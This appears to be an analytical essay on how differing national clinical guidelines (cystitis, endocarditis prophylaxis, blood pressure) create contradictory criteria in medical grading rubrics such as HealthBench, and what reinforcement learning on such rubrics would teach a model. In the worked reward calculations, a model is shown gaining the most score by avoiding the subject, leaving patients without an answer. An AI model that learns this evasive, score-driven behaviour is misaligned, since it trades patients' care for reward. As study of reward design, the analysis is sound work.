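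A rubric criterion that rewards "ten days of penicillin" is compatible with both the IDSA and NICE guidelines, but one that rewards "five days" would contradict the IDSA's. The shorter course would be a sensible way to reduce antibiotic use in Leeds, but where rheumatic fever is common, it could leave bacteria in the throat of a child who seems to have recovered.

### Bladder infections: which drug, and for how many days

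For a simple bladder infection (cystitis) in a non-pregnant woman, British and American guidelines share a leading drug but differ on how long she should take it. The British advice is in NICE's *UTI (lower)* (2019). The main American source is the IDSA's *International Clinical Practice Guidelines for the Treatment of Acute Uncomplicated Cystitis and Pyelonephritis in Women* (2011), written with a European society.

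| Drug | NICE | IDSA, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin | First choice, 3 days | First choice, 5 days |
| Trimethoprim | First choice if the risk of resistance is low, 3 days | Usually combined with sulfamethoxazole, 3 days, if local resistance is no more than 20% |
| Fosfomycin | Second choice, single dose | First choice, single dose |
| Pivmecillinam | Second choice, 3 days | An option where available, 3–7 days |

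NICE last reviewed its guideline in April 2019. The IDSA published new guidance in 2025, but only for complicated urinary infections. The IDSA now classes an infection as uncomplicated, in men as well as women, if it is confined to the bladder and the patient has no fever. NICE lists treatment for men separately. A rubric writer who combined the new American definition with the British table for women could therefore reward three days of nitrofurantoin for a man, when NICE recommends seven.

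The advice on trimethoprim varies with local circumstances. The American guideline supports trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole if 10% of infections in a city are resistant, but not if 30% are. NICE tells prescribers to consider recent trimethoprim use, earlier urine test results, the woman's age and local resistance data, but sets no percentage. The criteria "recommends trimethoprim" and "avoids trimethoprim" can therefore each be correct for different women, even in the same city.

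National guidelines often differ less on cystitis than on other infections. *Alignment of national standard treatment guidelines with WHO AWaRe* (2026) found moderate agreement overall between countries' first-line choices for adults and the AWaRe book, with higher agreement for cystitis than for pneumonia, ear infections or dental infections.

A woman is advised to take nitrofurantoin for three days in Leeds but five in Chicago, probably because the bodies that wrote the guidelines wanted different amounts of evidence before shortening the course and put different outcomes first. Local resistance does not explain the difference. In *Duration of antibacterial treatment for uncomplicated urinary tract infection in women* (2005), Milo and colleagues reviewed trials comparing three days of antibiotics with five or more. The shorter courses relieved symptoms about as well but cleared the bacteria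 from fewer women. Most of the trials used other drugs, so they give only indirect support for three days of nitrofurantoin.

A rubric writer who followed NICE would probably write "recommends nitrofurantoin for three days", and one who followed the IDSA would probably write "recommends nitrofurantoin for five days". These criteria contradict each other. Telling the model where the woman lives establishes only which convention her doctor will follow. The difference matters little, since either course cures most women and a woman who still has symptoms can go back to her doctor.

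Missing a kidney infection is much more dangerous than getting the length of treatment wrong. Fever, pain in the side or vomiting suggest that the infection has spread, and nitrofurantoin does not reach high enough levels in the kidney to treat it. NICE refers clinicians to a separate guideline for such patients. NICE also has a separate table for pregnant women and restricts nitrofurantoin in people with poor kidney function. If most of a rubric's points depended on the choice between three and five days, an answer could score highly without including any questions about fever or pregnancy.

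### Antibiotics before dental work

Infective endocarditis is an infection of the heart's valves or inner lining. It is rare, but up to a fifth of patients die in hospital. Bacteria from the mouth can cause it if they enter the blood, so dentists used to give many patients with heart conditions a single dose of antibiotics before extractions and similar work.

In 2007 the AHA restricted preventive antibiotics before dental work to the patients most likely to suffer badly from endocarditis, such as those with an artificial heart valve or a previous episode. The ESC did much the same in 2009. NICE went further in March 2008 and advised against them for all dental patients, including those at high risk. It argued that toothbrushing also puts bacteria into the blood, far more often than dental work does. No good trial had shown that the antibiotics worked, and a few patients might die of an allergic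 reaction.

In *Incidence of infective endocarditis in England, 2000–13* (2015), Dayer, Jones and colleagues compared trends in national prescribing and hospital records before and after the change. Prescriptions for preventive antibiotics fell from an average of 10,900 a month to 2,236. Endocarditis was already becoming more common, but it rose faster from March 2008. By March 2013 there were about 35 more cases a month than the earlier trend predicted. If the fall in prescribing caused all of them, that would be one extra case for roughly every 250 prescriptions that dentists no longer wrote.

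The study could not show that the fall in prescribing caused the extra cases of endocarditis. The population was ageing, more people were getting artificial valves and implanted devices, and hospitals may have become better at diagnosing and recording endocarditis. The records did not reliably identify the bacteria, so the researchers could not tell how many of the extra infections came from the mouth. The timing also fits poorly with a causal explanation, because prescribing fell sharply while the number of extra cases grew gradually over five years.

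A later analysis weakened the case further. In *Investigation of the impact of the NICE guidelines regarding antibiotic prophylaxis during invasive dental procedures*, Quan, Muller-Pebody and colleagues (2020) examined English records from 1998 to 2017 using several definitions of endocarditis and several statistical models. The most likely date for a change in the trend ranged from 2001 to 2015, depending on the definition and model, and they saw no notable change around March 2008.

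American data suggest the opposite. *Antibiotic Prophylaxis Against Infective Endocarditis Before Invasive Dental Procedures* (Thornhill, Gibson and colleagues, 2022) used insurance records covering nearly 8 million people. Among patients at high risk, endocarditis was more common in the four weeks after invasive dental work, and those who had taken antibiotics had about half the odds of developing it. This is more direct evidence than a national trend because it links each patient's dental work, antibiotics and infection. But the study wasn't randomized, so patients who took antibiotics may have differed in other ways.

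NICE reviewed the evidence in 2015 and kept its advice. In 2016 it added "routinely" to its statement that antibiotics were "not recommended". In 2018 it endorsed Scottish guidance that described high-risk patients and advised dentists to discuss antibiotics with them and, if necessary, with their cardiologists. The AHA kept its recommendation for high-risk patients in 2021, and the ESC raised its own to the highest class in 2023. RHDAustralia also lists heart conditions and procedures for which it recommends preventive antibiotics.

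The criteria below are for a person with an artificial heart valve who needs a tooth out.

| Reference guideline | Criterion |
|---|---|
| AHA or ESC | Recommends a single dose of antibiotics before the extraction |
| NICE, 2008 wording | Says that no antibiotic is needed |
| NICE, 2016 wording | Explains that antibiotics are not routine, and advises discussing them with the dentist or cardiologist beforehand |

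The first two contradict each other, and the patient's location does not resolve the contradiction, because an artificial valve is no safer in Britain than in the United States. The third does not rule out the antibiotic. An answer could report the American and European recommendation, explain that British practice is to decide case by case, and tell the patient to raise the question before the appointment. For a patient with a minor heart murmur and no high-risk condition, all these bodies would advise against routine antibiotics.

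A rubric writer who remembered only the 2008 wording could penalise a model for the advice most likely to protect this patient. The opposite mistake usually does less harm. In *Incidence and nature of adverse reactions to antibiotics used as endocarditis prophylaxis* (2015), Thornhill, Dayer and colleagues found no reported deaths from a single preventive dose of amoxicillin in England, but did find deaths after clindamycin, then the usual substitute for people allergic to penicillin. The AHA stopped recommending clindamycin for this purpose in 2021. A criterion that rewards recommending the antibiotic should therefore also require the model to ask about allergy.

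Rubric writers could also misapply the WHO's AWaRe book. Its advice against antibiotics before most dental procedures concerns infections at the site of the surgery, so a criterion that cited this advice as a reason to withhold antibiotics from someone with an artificial valve would be wrong.

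## What happens to a reward when its criteria follow different guidelines?

Conflicting advice can get into a set of training rubrics in three ways. One rubric can contain contradictory criteria, so no answer can earn full marks. Rubrics for similar questions can follow different countries' guidelines, so the same advice scores well on one question and badly on another. Or a rubric can assume a country that the patient never mentioned, which makes its scores misleading for patients elsewhere.

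### Contradictory criteria in one rubric

The best-documented example comes from HealthBench, and it isn't a guideline conflict. A breastfeeding mother with postpartum depression takes 50 mg of sertraline, an antidepressant. She asks when to take it so that she feels less groggy, and what else might help. Hisada and colleagues found these five criteria among the 21 in the rubric:

| Points | Criterion |
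|---|---|
| +7 | Suggests splitting or skipping a dose if fatigue is building up |
| −10 | Recommends changes such as splitting or skipping doses without advising her to consult her psychiatrist first |
| −8 | Suggests that changes to the schedule always require seeing a healthcare provider first |
| +5 | Suggests caffeine to counteract drowsiness |
| −9 | Recommends increasing caffeine while breastfeeding |

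The criteria clash because HealthBench merged several physicians' rubrics without reconciling them. Merging two guidelines would have the same effect on the score.

The three criteria about her dose would treat five possible answers as follows:

| Advice about the dose | Points |
|---|---|
| Split or skip a dose, with no mention of the psychiatrist | +7 − 10 = −3 |
| Split or skip a dose, but ask the psychiatrist first | +7 |
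| Split or skip a dose, but always see a provider before any change | +7 − 8 = −1 |
| Always see a provider before any change | −8 |
| Nothing | 0 |

An answer that tells her to skip doses on her own therefore scores higher than one that tells her to see a provider before changing anything. One of the Japanese reviewers warned that stopping an antidepressant without supervision risks withdrawal and relapse. The best answer on the list could also drop from +7 to −1 if the grader treated "ask your psychiatrist first" as "always see a provider". The grader cannot detect the contradiction because it checks each criterion separately, without access to the others.

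The caffeine criteria put a cap on the score. An answer that recommends more caffeine gains five points and loses nine, so it's better to leave caffeine out and get zero. (An answer might escape the penalty by suggesting a better time for coffee she already drinks.) But the five points still count towards the total by which the score is divided. If one criterion gives *a* points for some advice, another takes away *b* points for the same advice, and the rubric's positive points add up to *P*, then:

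highest reachable score = (*P* − the smaller of *a* and *b*) ÷ *P*

If the positive points added up to 60 (an invented total), the caffeine criteria would limit the score to 55/60, or 0.92. If the penalty were only three points, the highest-scoring answer would recommend caffeine, lose three points and score 57/60, or 0.95. The formula also applies when two positive criteria can't both be met, such as seven points for recommending medication at 134/84 and seven for advising against it.

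The Japanese team removed both contradictions without deleting any criteria. It changed the score for splitting or skipping doses from +7 to −10, and rewrote a caffeine criterion to explain that 200–300 mg a day, or two to three cups, has little effect on breast milk.

### When contradictory criteria weaken training

A cap on the score makes a model look worse on a test, but by itself it does little harm in training. The cap arises because the grader divides every answer's points by a total. That total cancels out when Zhu and colleagues' training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the answers to a prompt.

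Conflicting criteria do harm by giving different answers the same score. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) calls this "criterion collapse" and gives an example from a humour-detection task, in which a model-generated rubric had four criteria worth +1 and three worth −1, some of which conflicted. An answer that met both criteria in a conflicting pair got zero from them, and so did an answer that met neither. This left GRPO with less to learn from.

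Under Zhu and colleagues' scoring, conflicting criteria could also cancel out even if all of them are positive. Suppose one criterion supports medication at a given blood pressure and another opposes it. An answer that recommends medication gets +1 for the first and −1 for the second. An answer that advises against it gets −1 and +1, and an answer that ignores the subject gets 0 and 0. All three answers total zero, so the two criteria have no effect on whether the model recommends medication.

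The system has some protection against this. A reviewing model screens the criteria for logical contradictions before training. If all eight answers to a prompt still receive identical rewards, another model compares them in pairs, mainly on medical correctness. If conflicting guidelines caused the tie, the result could depend on which guideline that second model happened to favour.

Rubric generators that search several countries' sources could produce criteria that contradict each other because the guidelines do. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, built a generator that draws on the CDC, WHO, NICE, the NHS and the Mayo Clinic, among others. They describe one step as resolving conflicts between sources, but the prompt for that step contains only an instruction to record them. None of the published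 prompts gives a rule for choosing between countries' guidelines.

Later steps in that system favour adding criteria. Under the final audit's instructions, an extra criterion is better than a missing clinical fact. The model must also remove unsupported criteria, but a criterion based on NICE and a contradictory one based on the CDC would both have support. Chen and colleagues used their rubrics to grade and revise answers, not for reinforcement learning, so any contradictions have not yet affected a model's training.

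Showing the grader the whole rubric at once might help. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a weighted sum of separate verdicts with a single rating from 1 to 10, given by a grader that reads every criterion. The single rating produced the better model overall. A grader that sees two contradictory criteria together can choose between them, but the developer gets only one number and cannot see which guideline the grader chose.

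### When similar questions follow different countries

Because HealthBench's physicians have practised in many countries, answers to one question about blood pressure might be graded by American advice and answers to the next by British advice. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing test, criticises HealthBench for scoring different items by different standards with no formal link to the medical evidence. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, warn that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion could build regional biases into the scores.

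One part of HealthBench is probably less affected by conflicting guidelines. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes a subset of 3,671 conversations that share 34 criteria, each validated by several physicians. The criteria cover critical behaviour such as sending people to emergency care, and countries are less likely to disagree about that than about a drug threshold.

A simple example shows what a language model learns from mixed rubrics. Suppose that a share *p* of the rubrics on a subject follows guideline A and the rest follow guideline B. The questions don't name a country, so the language model cannot tell which guideline the rubric follows. An answer that matches the rubric's guideline gains *g* points, and one that gives the opposite advice loses *q*. If an answer names both guidelines, assume that the grader applies both the gain and the penalty.

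| Answer | Average points for the disputed advice |
|---|---|
| Recommends A | *pg* − (1 − *p*)*q* |
| Recommends B | (1 − *p*)*g* − *pq* |
| Names both | *g* − *q* |
| Silent on the subject | 0 |

Recommending A beats naming neither if *pg* − (1 − *p*)*q* > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *q*/(*g* + *q*). It beats naming both if *pg* − (1 − *p*)*q* > *g* − *q*, which simplifies to *p* > *g*/(*g* + *q*). Recommending A is therefore best when *p* is above both fractions, and by the same reasoning, recommending B is best when *p* is below both.

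Between the two fractions, an answer scores highest by naming both guidelines if the gain is larger than the penalty, and by naming neither if the penalty is larger. Outside that range, an answer always scores highest by following the majority guideline.

Suppose *g* is 8 and the rubric has 20 other points, which all four answers earn, for a total of 28. If the penalty is 6 and 70% of the rubrics follow A, an answer that recommends A scores, on average, (20 + 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 6) ÷ 28 = 0.85.

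| Answer | *q* = 6, *p* = 0.7 | *q* = 10, *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends A | **0.85** | 0.68 |
| Recommends B | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Names both | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Silent on the subject | 0.71 | **0.71** |

In the first case, the model scores highest by giving A's advice to everyone. Its average of 0.85 combines a perfect 1.0 on A's rubrics with 0.5 on B's. In the second case, it scores highest by avoiding the subject, so a patient who asks whether to start a drug gets no answer.

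The width of the band depends on how different the gain and the penalty are:

| Penalty, with a gain of 8 | Values of *p* for which neither guideline wins | Best answer in that band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any mix of rubrics | Names both |
| 2 | 0.20 to 0.80 | Names both |
| 6 | 0.43 to 0.57 | Names both |
| 8 | None | – |
| 10 | 0.44 to 0.56 | Silent |

If each rubric penalises the other guideline's advice about as heavily as it rewards its own, even a small majority of rubrics determines which advice the model learns to give. This is true whichever guideline applies to most patients. If 70% of the rubrics were American and 70% of the users British, the model would still earn the most reward by giving the American advice.

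Harsh penalties could therefore help explain the evasive answers about screening that Johnson and Gaissmaier found, although many other features of training could also cause them.

An answer can leave out guideline advice without losing points only if the rubric doesn't penalise omissions. One HealthBench rubric on leg cramps gave nine points for advising medical care if severe cramps persisted and took away nine for failing to do so, though Hisada and colleagues deleted the penalty as a duplicate. A rubric that applied both a reward and a penalty to guideline advice would also take points from an answer that left the advice out.

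The score for an answer that names both recommendations depends heavily on the grader. If the grader gave the eight points without the penalty, the answer would score 1.0 under every rubric and always win. If the grader withheld the eight points because the answer didn't commit to a recommendation, but still applied the six-point penalty, the answer would score only 0.5.

### Scores and comparisons can teach different answers

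*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's feedback but never reaches the learning system. The patient's unnamed country is an example.

A published illustration uses a chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less often, which helps most users slightly and hurts low-income students badly. A patient whose country has few rubrics is in a similar position to those low-income students.

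Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the kind of feedback. A system trained by ordinary regression on numerical scores learns the average score for each answer, as in the calculation above. A system trained on comparisons between pairs of answers ranks them by Borda count, which is based on how often each answer beats the others.

The two methods can disagree about the same four answers. Suppose the gain is 8, the penalty is 6 and 60% of the rubrics follow A:

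| Answer | Average score | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends A | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| Recommends B | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Names both | 0.79 | **0.67** |
| Silent on the subject | 0.71 | 0.33 |

Recommending A wins every comparison under A's rubrics and loses every one under B's. Naming both comes second under either rubric, so it always beats two of the other three answers. It therefore wins the most comparisons when A's share of the rubrics is between one third and two thirds, as long as the gain is larger than the penalty. With average scores, naming both comes out ahead only when A's share is between 0.43 and 0.57. The ranges differ because comparisons record which answer won but not by how much. Switching from rubric scores to comparisons could therefore change which advice a model learns, even if the criteria stay the same.

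Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose detecting hidden context by estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on data from two groups of raters, one told to prefer helpful and honest answers and the other to prefer answers that refused harmful requests. The method detected the conflict between the two goals. A developer could look for a similar sign in rubric scores, such as the same advice earning full marks on one question and a penalty on a similar one.

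### Why the conflict is hard to see during training

GRPO compares only answers scored with the same rubric. Suppose the model writes eight otherwise equal answers about a blood pressure reading, four recommending a drug and four advising against it. Under an American rubric, the first four get an advantage of about +0.94 each and the other four get about −0.94. A rubric that follows a conflicting guideline would reverse these values, but the values contain no information about that.

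A British rubric for a similar question does reverse the rewards, but the training program treats that question as a separate prompt. Zhu and colleagues' program handled 32 prompts at a time out of more than 5,000, so two questions about the same threshold would usually fall into different batches. Each batch would look consistent, and the conflict would appear only as updates that pushed the model in opposite directions at different times.

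If 70% of the rubrics were American, the average advantage for recommending the drug would start at about 0.7 × 0.94 − 0.3 × 0.94 = +0.37, so training would make the model recommend it more often. Eventually all eight answers to a British prompt might recommend the drug. The British rubric would then give them all the same low mark for that advice, so it could no longer correct the model.

Some training methods could also hide evidence of guideline conflicts. According to Zhu and colleagues, a system called InfiMed-ORBIT leaves out groups of answers whose rewards vary too little. If a model consistently followed another country's advice on a question, and its answers did about equally well on the other criteria, the system would skip that question. A developer looking for these conflicts should therefore check prompts with uniformly low scores before discarding them.

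The bands calculated above are approximate because GRPO doesn't simply maximise the average score. When a group contains two kinds of answer, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages the same whether the scores differ by two points or by 14. The size of the gains and penalties matters more when a group also contains answers that name both guidelines or avoid the subject.

### What changes when the question names a country

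If British questions mention Britain and American ones mention the United States, the model can learn a separate answer for each, so *p* is effectively 1 for American questions and 0 for British ones. In the first worked example, the average score could then rise from 0.85 to 1.0, because the model would no longer have to lose points on 30% of the questions.

Naming the country in the question works only if the rubric follows that country's guidelines. A physician in Chicago could still write a criterion based on American guidelines for a patient in Leeds. Naming the country also doesn't settle disputes within it, such as the one between American medical organizations over mammograms at age 46.

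Even if a question doesn't name the patient's country, its language, spelling, units or drug names may narrow it down. A patient who asks about paracetamol, for example, is probably not American, because Americans call it acetaminophen. A model could learn to use such clues, but they can mislead. A patient who writes in Spanish might live in Madrid, Mexico City or Miami.

### A rubric that assumes one country

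If every rubric on a subject follows the same country's guidelines, *p* is 1 and the model learns to give that country's advice to everyone. Because the rubrics agree with one another, the model can get a perfect score while giving the wrong advice to patients elsewhere.

A HealthBench case about sudden chest pain was originally in Brazilian Portuguese, and one criterion gives nine points for telling the person to call a Brazilian emergency number. Hisada and colleagues translated the case into Japanese and collected 54 answers from 18 models. None met the translated criterion. After the team replaced the Brazilian numbers with Japan's 119, 48 of the same 54 answers met it. The other six advised emergency care but didn't give the number.

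The assumption in this criterion might do little harm at first in training. If no answer gives the Brazilian number, none earns the nine points, and the criterion does not affect the advantages. But if one answer in eight gave the number and the answers were otherwise equal, that answer would get an advantage of about +2.5, and the model would start learning to give people in Japan a number that doesn't work there.

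A blood pressure threshold is likely to affect the model sooner, because the model may already recommend medication in some answers and not in others. The reward can then push it towards the assumed country's guideline from the first training step.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) sorts the faults of medical rubrics into types, one of which covers criteria that embed incorrect assumptions or impose needlessly narrow requirements. The American threshold would count as such a fault for a patient in Leeds, but an American reviewer might share the assumption behind it and miss the fault. The types also apply only to a single criterion or rubric, so they would not cover two rubrics that are sound on their own but contradict each other.

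Openly basing the criteria on one country's guidelines is less risky. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, is explicitly adapted to Chinese practice, so a developer can see where its rewards apply. Training on it together with HealthBench would mix different countries' rubrics, although the Chinese text would give the model a strong clue about which to follow.

### Nobody seems to have run the direct experiment

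No published experiment appears to have trained one model on two countries' rubrics for the same questions and measured which advice it learned. The predictions above therefore come from the scoring and training formulas, and a real model might behave differently.

Gunjal and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with the physicians' own rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 34.8%, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on a grader's ratings without a rubric. This suggests that a model can learn a good deal from mixed rubrics.

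But this result cannot show what happened where guidelines conflict, because the test questions came from the same pool as the training questions and probably had a similar mix of countries. A model that learned the majority's advice would be rewarded for it on both sets of questions.

A direct experiment could use the 731 patient scenarios that Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) created in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. Each scenario has one set of American criteria and one set of international criteria. To create them, a language model compared the American and international editions of BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work, on 82 topics. It looked for differences in areas such as diagnostic thresholds, first-choice drugs and dose limits, and turned each difference into a scenario. The researchers used the scenarios to test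 models but did not train models on them.

A researcher could train copies of one model on different mixes of the two sets, from 10% American to 90%, and count how often each copy gave either country's advice, named both or avoided the subject. If the calculation above is right, the advice should switch quickly near an even split when gains and penalties are similar. Adding the country to half of the questions would test whether naming it removes the conflict. The international edition is an imperfect opposite because it draws on American, British, European and other guidelines, so rubrics from two named countries would give a clearer result.

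## How often does changing the country change the grade?

When Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers with two versions of a HealthBench rubric, one translated into Japanese and one also adapted to Japanese care, 17.7% of verdicts on the modified criteria changed. Grading unmodified criteria a second time changed 7.3% of verdicts. These figures, from their Japanese adaptation JHealthBench-L, are the closest available measurement of how much a grade depends on the country a rubric was written for, although countries differ in more than their guidelines.

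### Adapting 79 consultations

In the first of four stages, GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and criteria and estimated how much each would need to change for Japan. The researchers then picked 300 candidate conversations with patients across 15 specialties. They deliberately included many that needed changes, so GPT-5.5 had rated only 30 of the 300 as usable once translated.

In the second stage, five specialists worked through GPT-5.5's proposed changes to 80 of the conversations. In the third, two other physicians reviewed each case without knowing whether a given line came from the translation, the model or the specialist. Both physicians approved 93.6% of the criteria. In the fourth, a group that included physicians settled the remaining disputes and dropped one conversation, a request to translate English into French. That left 79 conversations with 1,022 criteria, or about 13 each.

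The physicians cost about 860,000 yen in total, or 11,000 yen per conversation, with an hour of work planned for each. At that rate, adapting all 5,000 HealthBench conversations would take 5,000 hours and 55 million yen, and another country would have to pay for its own adaptation. Sending physicians only the rubrics that need work would be cheaper, but those are hard to identify. GPT-5.5's estimate of how much a rubric needed to change matched the specialist's for only 33 of 79 rubrics, while two physicians agreed on 43 of 80.

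An earlier study, *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025), used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of physicians to judge how well the whole of HealthBench fits Japan. The model rated 82.1% of the conversations as directly usable, but only 39.1% of the rubric criteria. The 39.1% is a rough guide at best, because the criteria counts add up to 5,000 and so seem to represent one judgement per conversation, not one for each of the 48,562 criteria.

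In that study, one criterion on diet for type 2 diabetes listed foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, and the grader failed an answer that suggested tofu and natto instead. Another criterion covered the use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, without a doctor's supervision. In Japan the drug is available only on prescription.

### The same answers under two rubrics

For JHealthBench-L, 18 models each wrote three answers to every conversation: five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, five general open models, seven with extra training in Japanese, and one with extra medical training. The adaptation changed the conversation in 35 cases, so the researchers measured changed verdicts only in the other 44, where they could grade the same answers with both rubrics.

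| Type of criterion | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Same text and points in both rubrics | 7.3% |
| Reworded translation | 10.7% |
| Edited by the model or rewritten by a specialist | 17.8–19.1% |
| Adapted specifically to Japan | 25.5% |
| Changed during the later reviews | 28.3% |
| **All criteria with modified text** | **17.7%** |

The grader was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model whose output varies from run to run, which explains the 7.3%. Some of the changes in the other rows are also noise. Suppose that a share *r* of verdicts really change, and that noise reverses a share *n* of all verdicts, whether or not they really changed. The observed share *f* is then:

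*f* = *r*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n*, so *r* = (*f* − *n*) ÷ (1 − 2*n*)

With *n* at 7.3%, about 12% of verdicts on modified criteria really changed, as did about 21% of verdicts on criteria adapted to Japan. A typical rubric has 13 criteria, and about three-quarters of them were modified, so the adaptation changed roughly one verdict per answer.

One verdict can be worth a lot of points. In the chest pain case with the Brazilian emergency numbers, Claude Opus 5.5 told the person to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive. Its answer scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the Japanese one, although four of the 25 verdicts differed. One of the four was about a penalty for not telling the person to take aspirin.

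The translated rubrics also penalised some answers unfairly. On the negative criteria that the team adapted to Japan, answers were penalised 7.1 percentage points less often than before, though the uncertainty range is 0.6 to 11.7 points.

Physicians checked the grader's accuracy mainly on the Japanese rubric. The grader agreed with their final verdicts more closely than two physicians agreed with each other before discussion (0.85 against 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). On the translated rubric, they checked only the 240 criteria worded the same in both versions. If the grader was less reliable on awkwardly translated criteria, some of the changed verdicts come from its mistakes.

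### Why the rankings barely moved

The models' average score rose by only 0.027, from 0.424 to 0.451, and their ranking stayed much the same. Hisada and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 if every pair of models keeps its order. Their tau of 0.817 means that 139 of the 153 pairs among the 18 models kept their order and 14 swapped, since (139 − 14) ÷ 153 = 0.817.

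The top two models and the bottom three kept their places. Qwen3-32B fell furthest, from ninth to fourteenth, although its score dropped by only 0.008. Several models just below it had gained a little.

Rankings can stay the same even when many verdicts change, because the models' scores are far apart. Scores under the translated rubrics ranged from 0.28 to 0.56, and no model's score moved by more than 0.08. Averaging also shrinks the effect of any one case. The Claude Opus 5.5 answer gained 0.33, which adds only 0.004 to the model's overall score when averaged over 79 conversations.

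Some rubric faults lower every model's score equally. The criterion requiring a Brazilian emergency number, for example, lowered all 18 models' scores without changing their order. Gains and losses within a conversation can also cancel out. In the 44 cases with identical conversations, the average score rose by only 0.018, which is within the margin of error.

Other tests show the same pattern when the grader changes instead of the rubric. In *ProactBench* (2026), three grader models agreed only moderately on individual labels, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.46 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed much more closely on how to rank the models they graded, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.89.

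A Japanese hospital could therefore probably use a translated test to choose between a strong model and a weak one, but not to find out whether a model's advice on a particular condition suits Japan.

### How much of the change comes from guidelines

JHealthBench-L does not separate guideline conflicts from other differences between countries. The specialists could mark one or more reasons for revising a case:

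| Reason for revision | Cases (of 79) |
|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 19 |
| Drugs and devices | 15 |
| Care pathways, such as where to seek treatment | 14 |
| Language | 11 |
| Emergency contacts | 10 |

Guidelines were the most common of these reasons, but the specialists marked them in only a quarter of the cases. A mark doesn't prove that two guidelines conflict. A specialist might replace an American guideline with a Japanese one that gives the same advice, or change only the name of a blood pressure stage. The study reports no separate rate of changed verdicts for the 19 cases.

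Average scores rose most in conversations about managing chronic disease (by 0.041) and about prevention and general health information (by 0.051), which depend heavily on national guidelines and public programmes. They barely changed in conversations about urgent symptoms or psychological support. This hints that guidelines matter, but differences in drugs and screening services could produce the same pattern.

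The comparison also includes repairs to HealthBench's own mistakes, such as the contradictory advice on sertraline. Another criterion deducted eight points from an answer for explaining what to do while waiting for an ambulance, and the reviewers changed the −8 to +8. About a third of the 67 items flagged in review had faults from the original test, and an American team correcting HealthBench for American patients would have changed some of the same verdicts.

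Guideline conflict explains an unknown share of the 12% of verdicts that really changed. The 12% figure also doesn't apply to HealthBench as a whole, because the researchers chose cases that were likely to need changes.

The team has released its revision records, which include the reasons and sources for the model's proposed changes. Another researcher could pick out the criteria that cite a guideline, find those where the American guideline gives incompatible advice, and count how often their verdicts changed.

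### When two physicians grade the same answer

If guideline conflict affects grading, it might also appear as disagreement between HealthBench's own physicians. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a single criterion. At least two physicians judged each of the 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5%.

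The researchers then estimated how much of the variation in verdicts depended on the criterion and how much on the physician:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Which criterion it was | 15.8% |
| Which physician graded it | 2.4% |
| Unexplained | 81.8% |

The unexplained share includes both disagreement between physicians and differences between answers, since some answers meet a criterion and others don't even when every physician agrees. A disagreement rate of 22.5% between two graders corresponds to a variance of about 0.11, roughly three-fifths of the total variance of 0.18. The physicians' specialties, the length of the answers and the wording of the criteria explained little of the disagreement.

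Missing information had a clearer effect. For some of the conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether anything was uncertain and whether more information could resolve it.

| Type of conversation | Disputed verdicts | Odds of a dispute, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | – |
| Only true medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

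Even this distinction explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree.

In the middle row, physicians disagreed no more often when medicine itself had no clear answer. This doesn't rule out an effect of guideline conflict, because such a conflict may not look like medical uncertainty to the people grading. A physician in Chicago and one in Leeds can each be sure when to start a blood pressure drug and still disagree. A conversation that leaves out the patient's country might instead belong in the last row, with those that leave out the patient's age or a pregnancy. The higher odds of disagreement in that row are therefore compatible with guideline conflict, but they don't show that it caused any of the disputes.

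The data also leave out most of the criteria where guidelines are likely to conflict. They cover only HealthBench's 34 shared criteria, which make up 14.1% of the total according to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). Physicians wrote the other 85.9% for individual questions, and those criteria are more likely to include specific thresholds and drug choices.

The grading task also hides conflicts. A British physician can agree that an answer meets the criterion "recommends medication" and still think the advice is wrong for the patient. The conflict would have arisen earlier, when someone wrote the criterion.

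Borgohain and Mariathas did not test whether physicians from different countries graded differently. The 2.4% for physicians reflects only each physician's overall strictness. If British physicians were stricter than American ones about early medication but more lenient about something else, the difference would fall into the unexplained share. That share would also include inconsistency in a physician's own grading, which the researchers could not measure because no physician graded the same answer twice. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormalities reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

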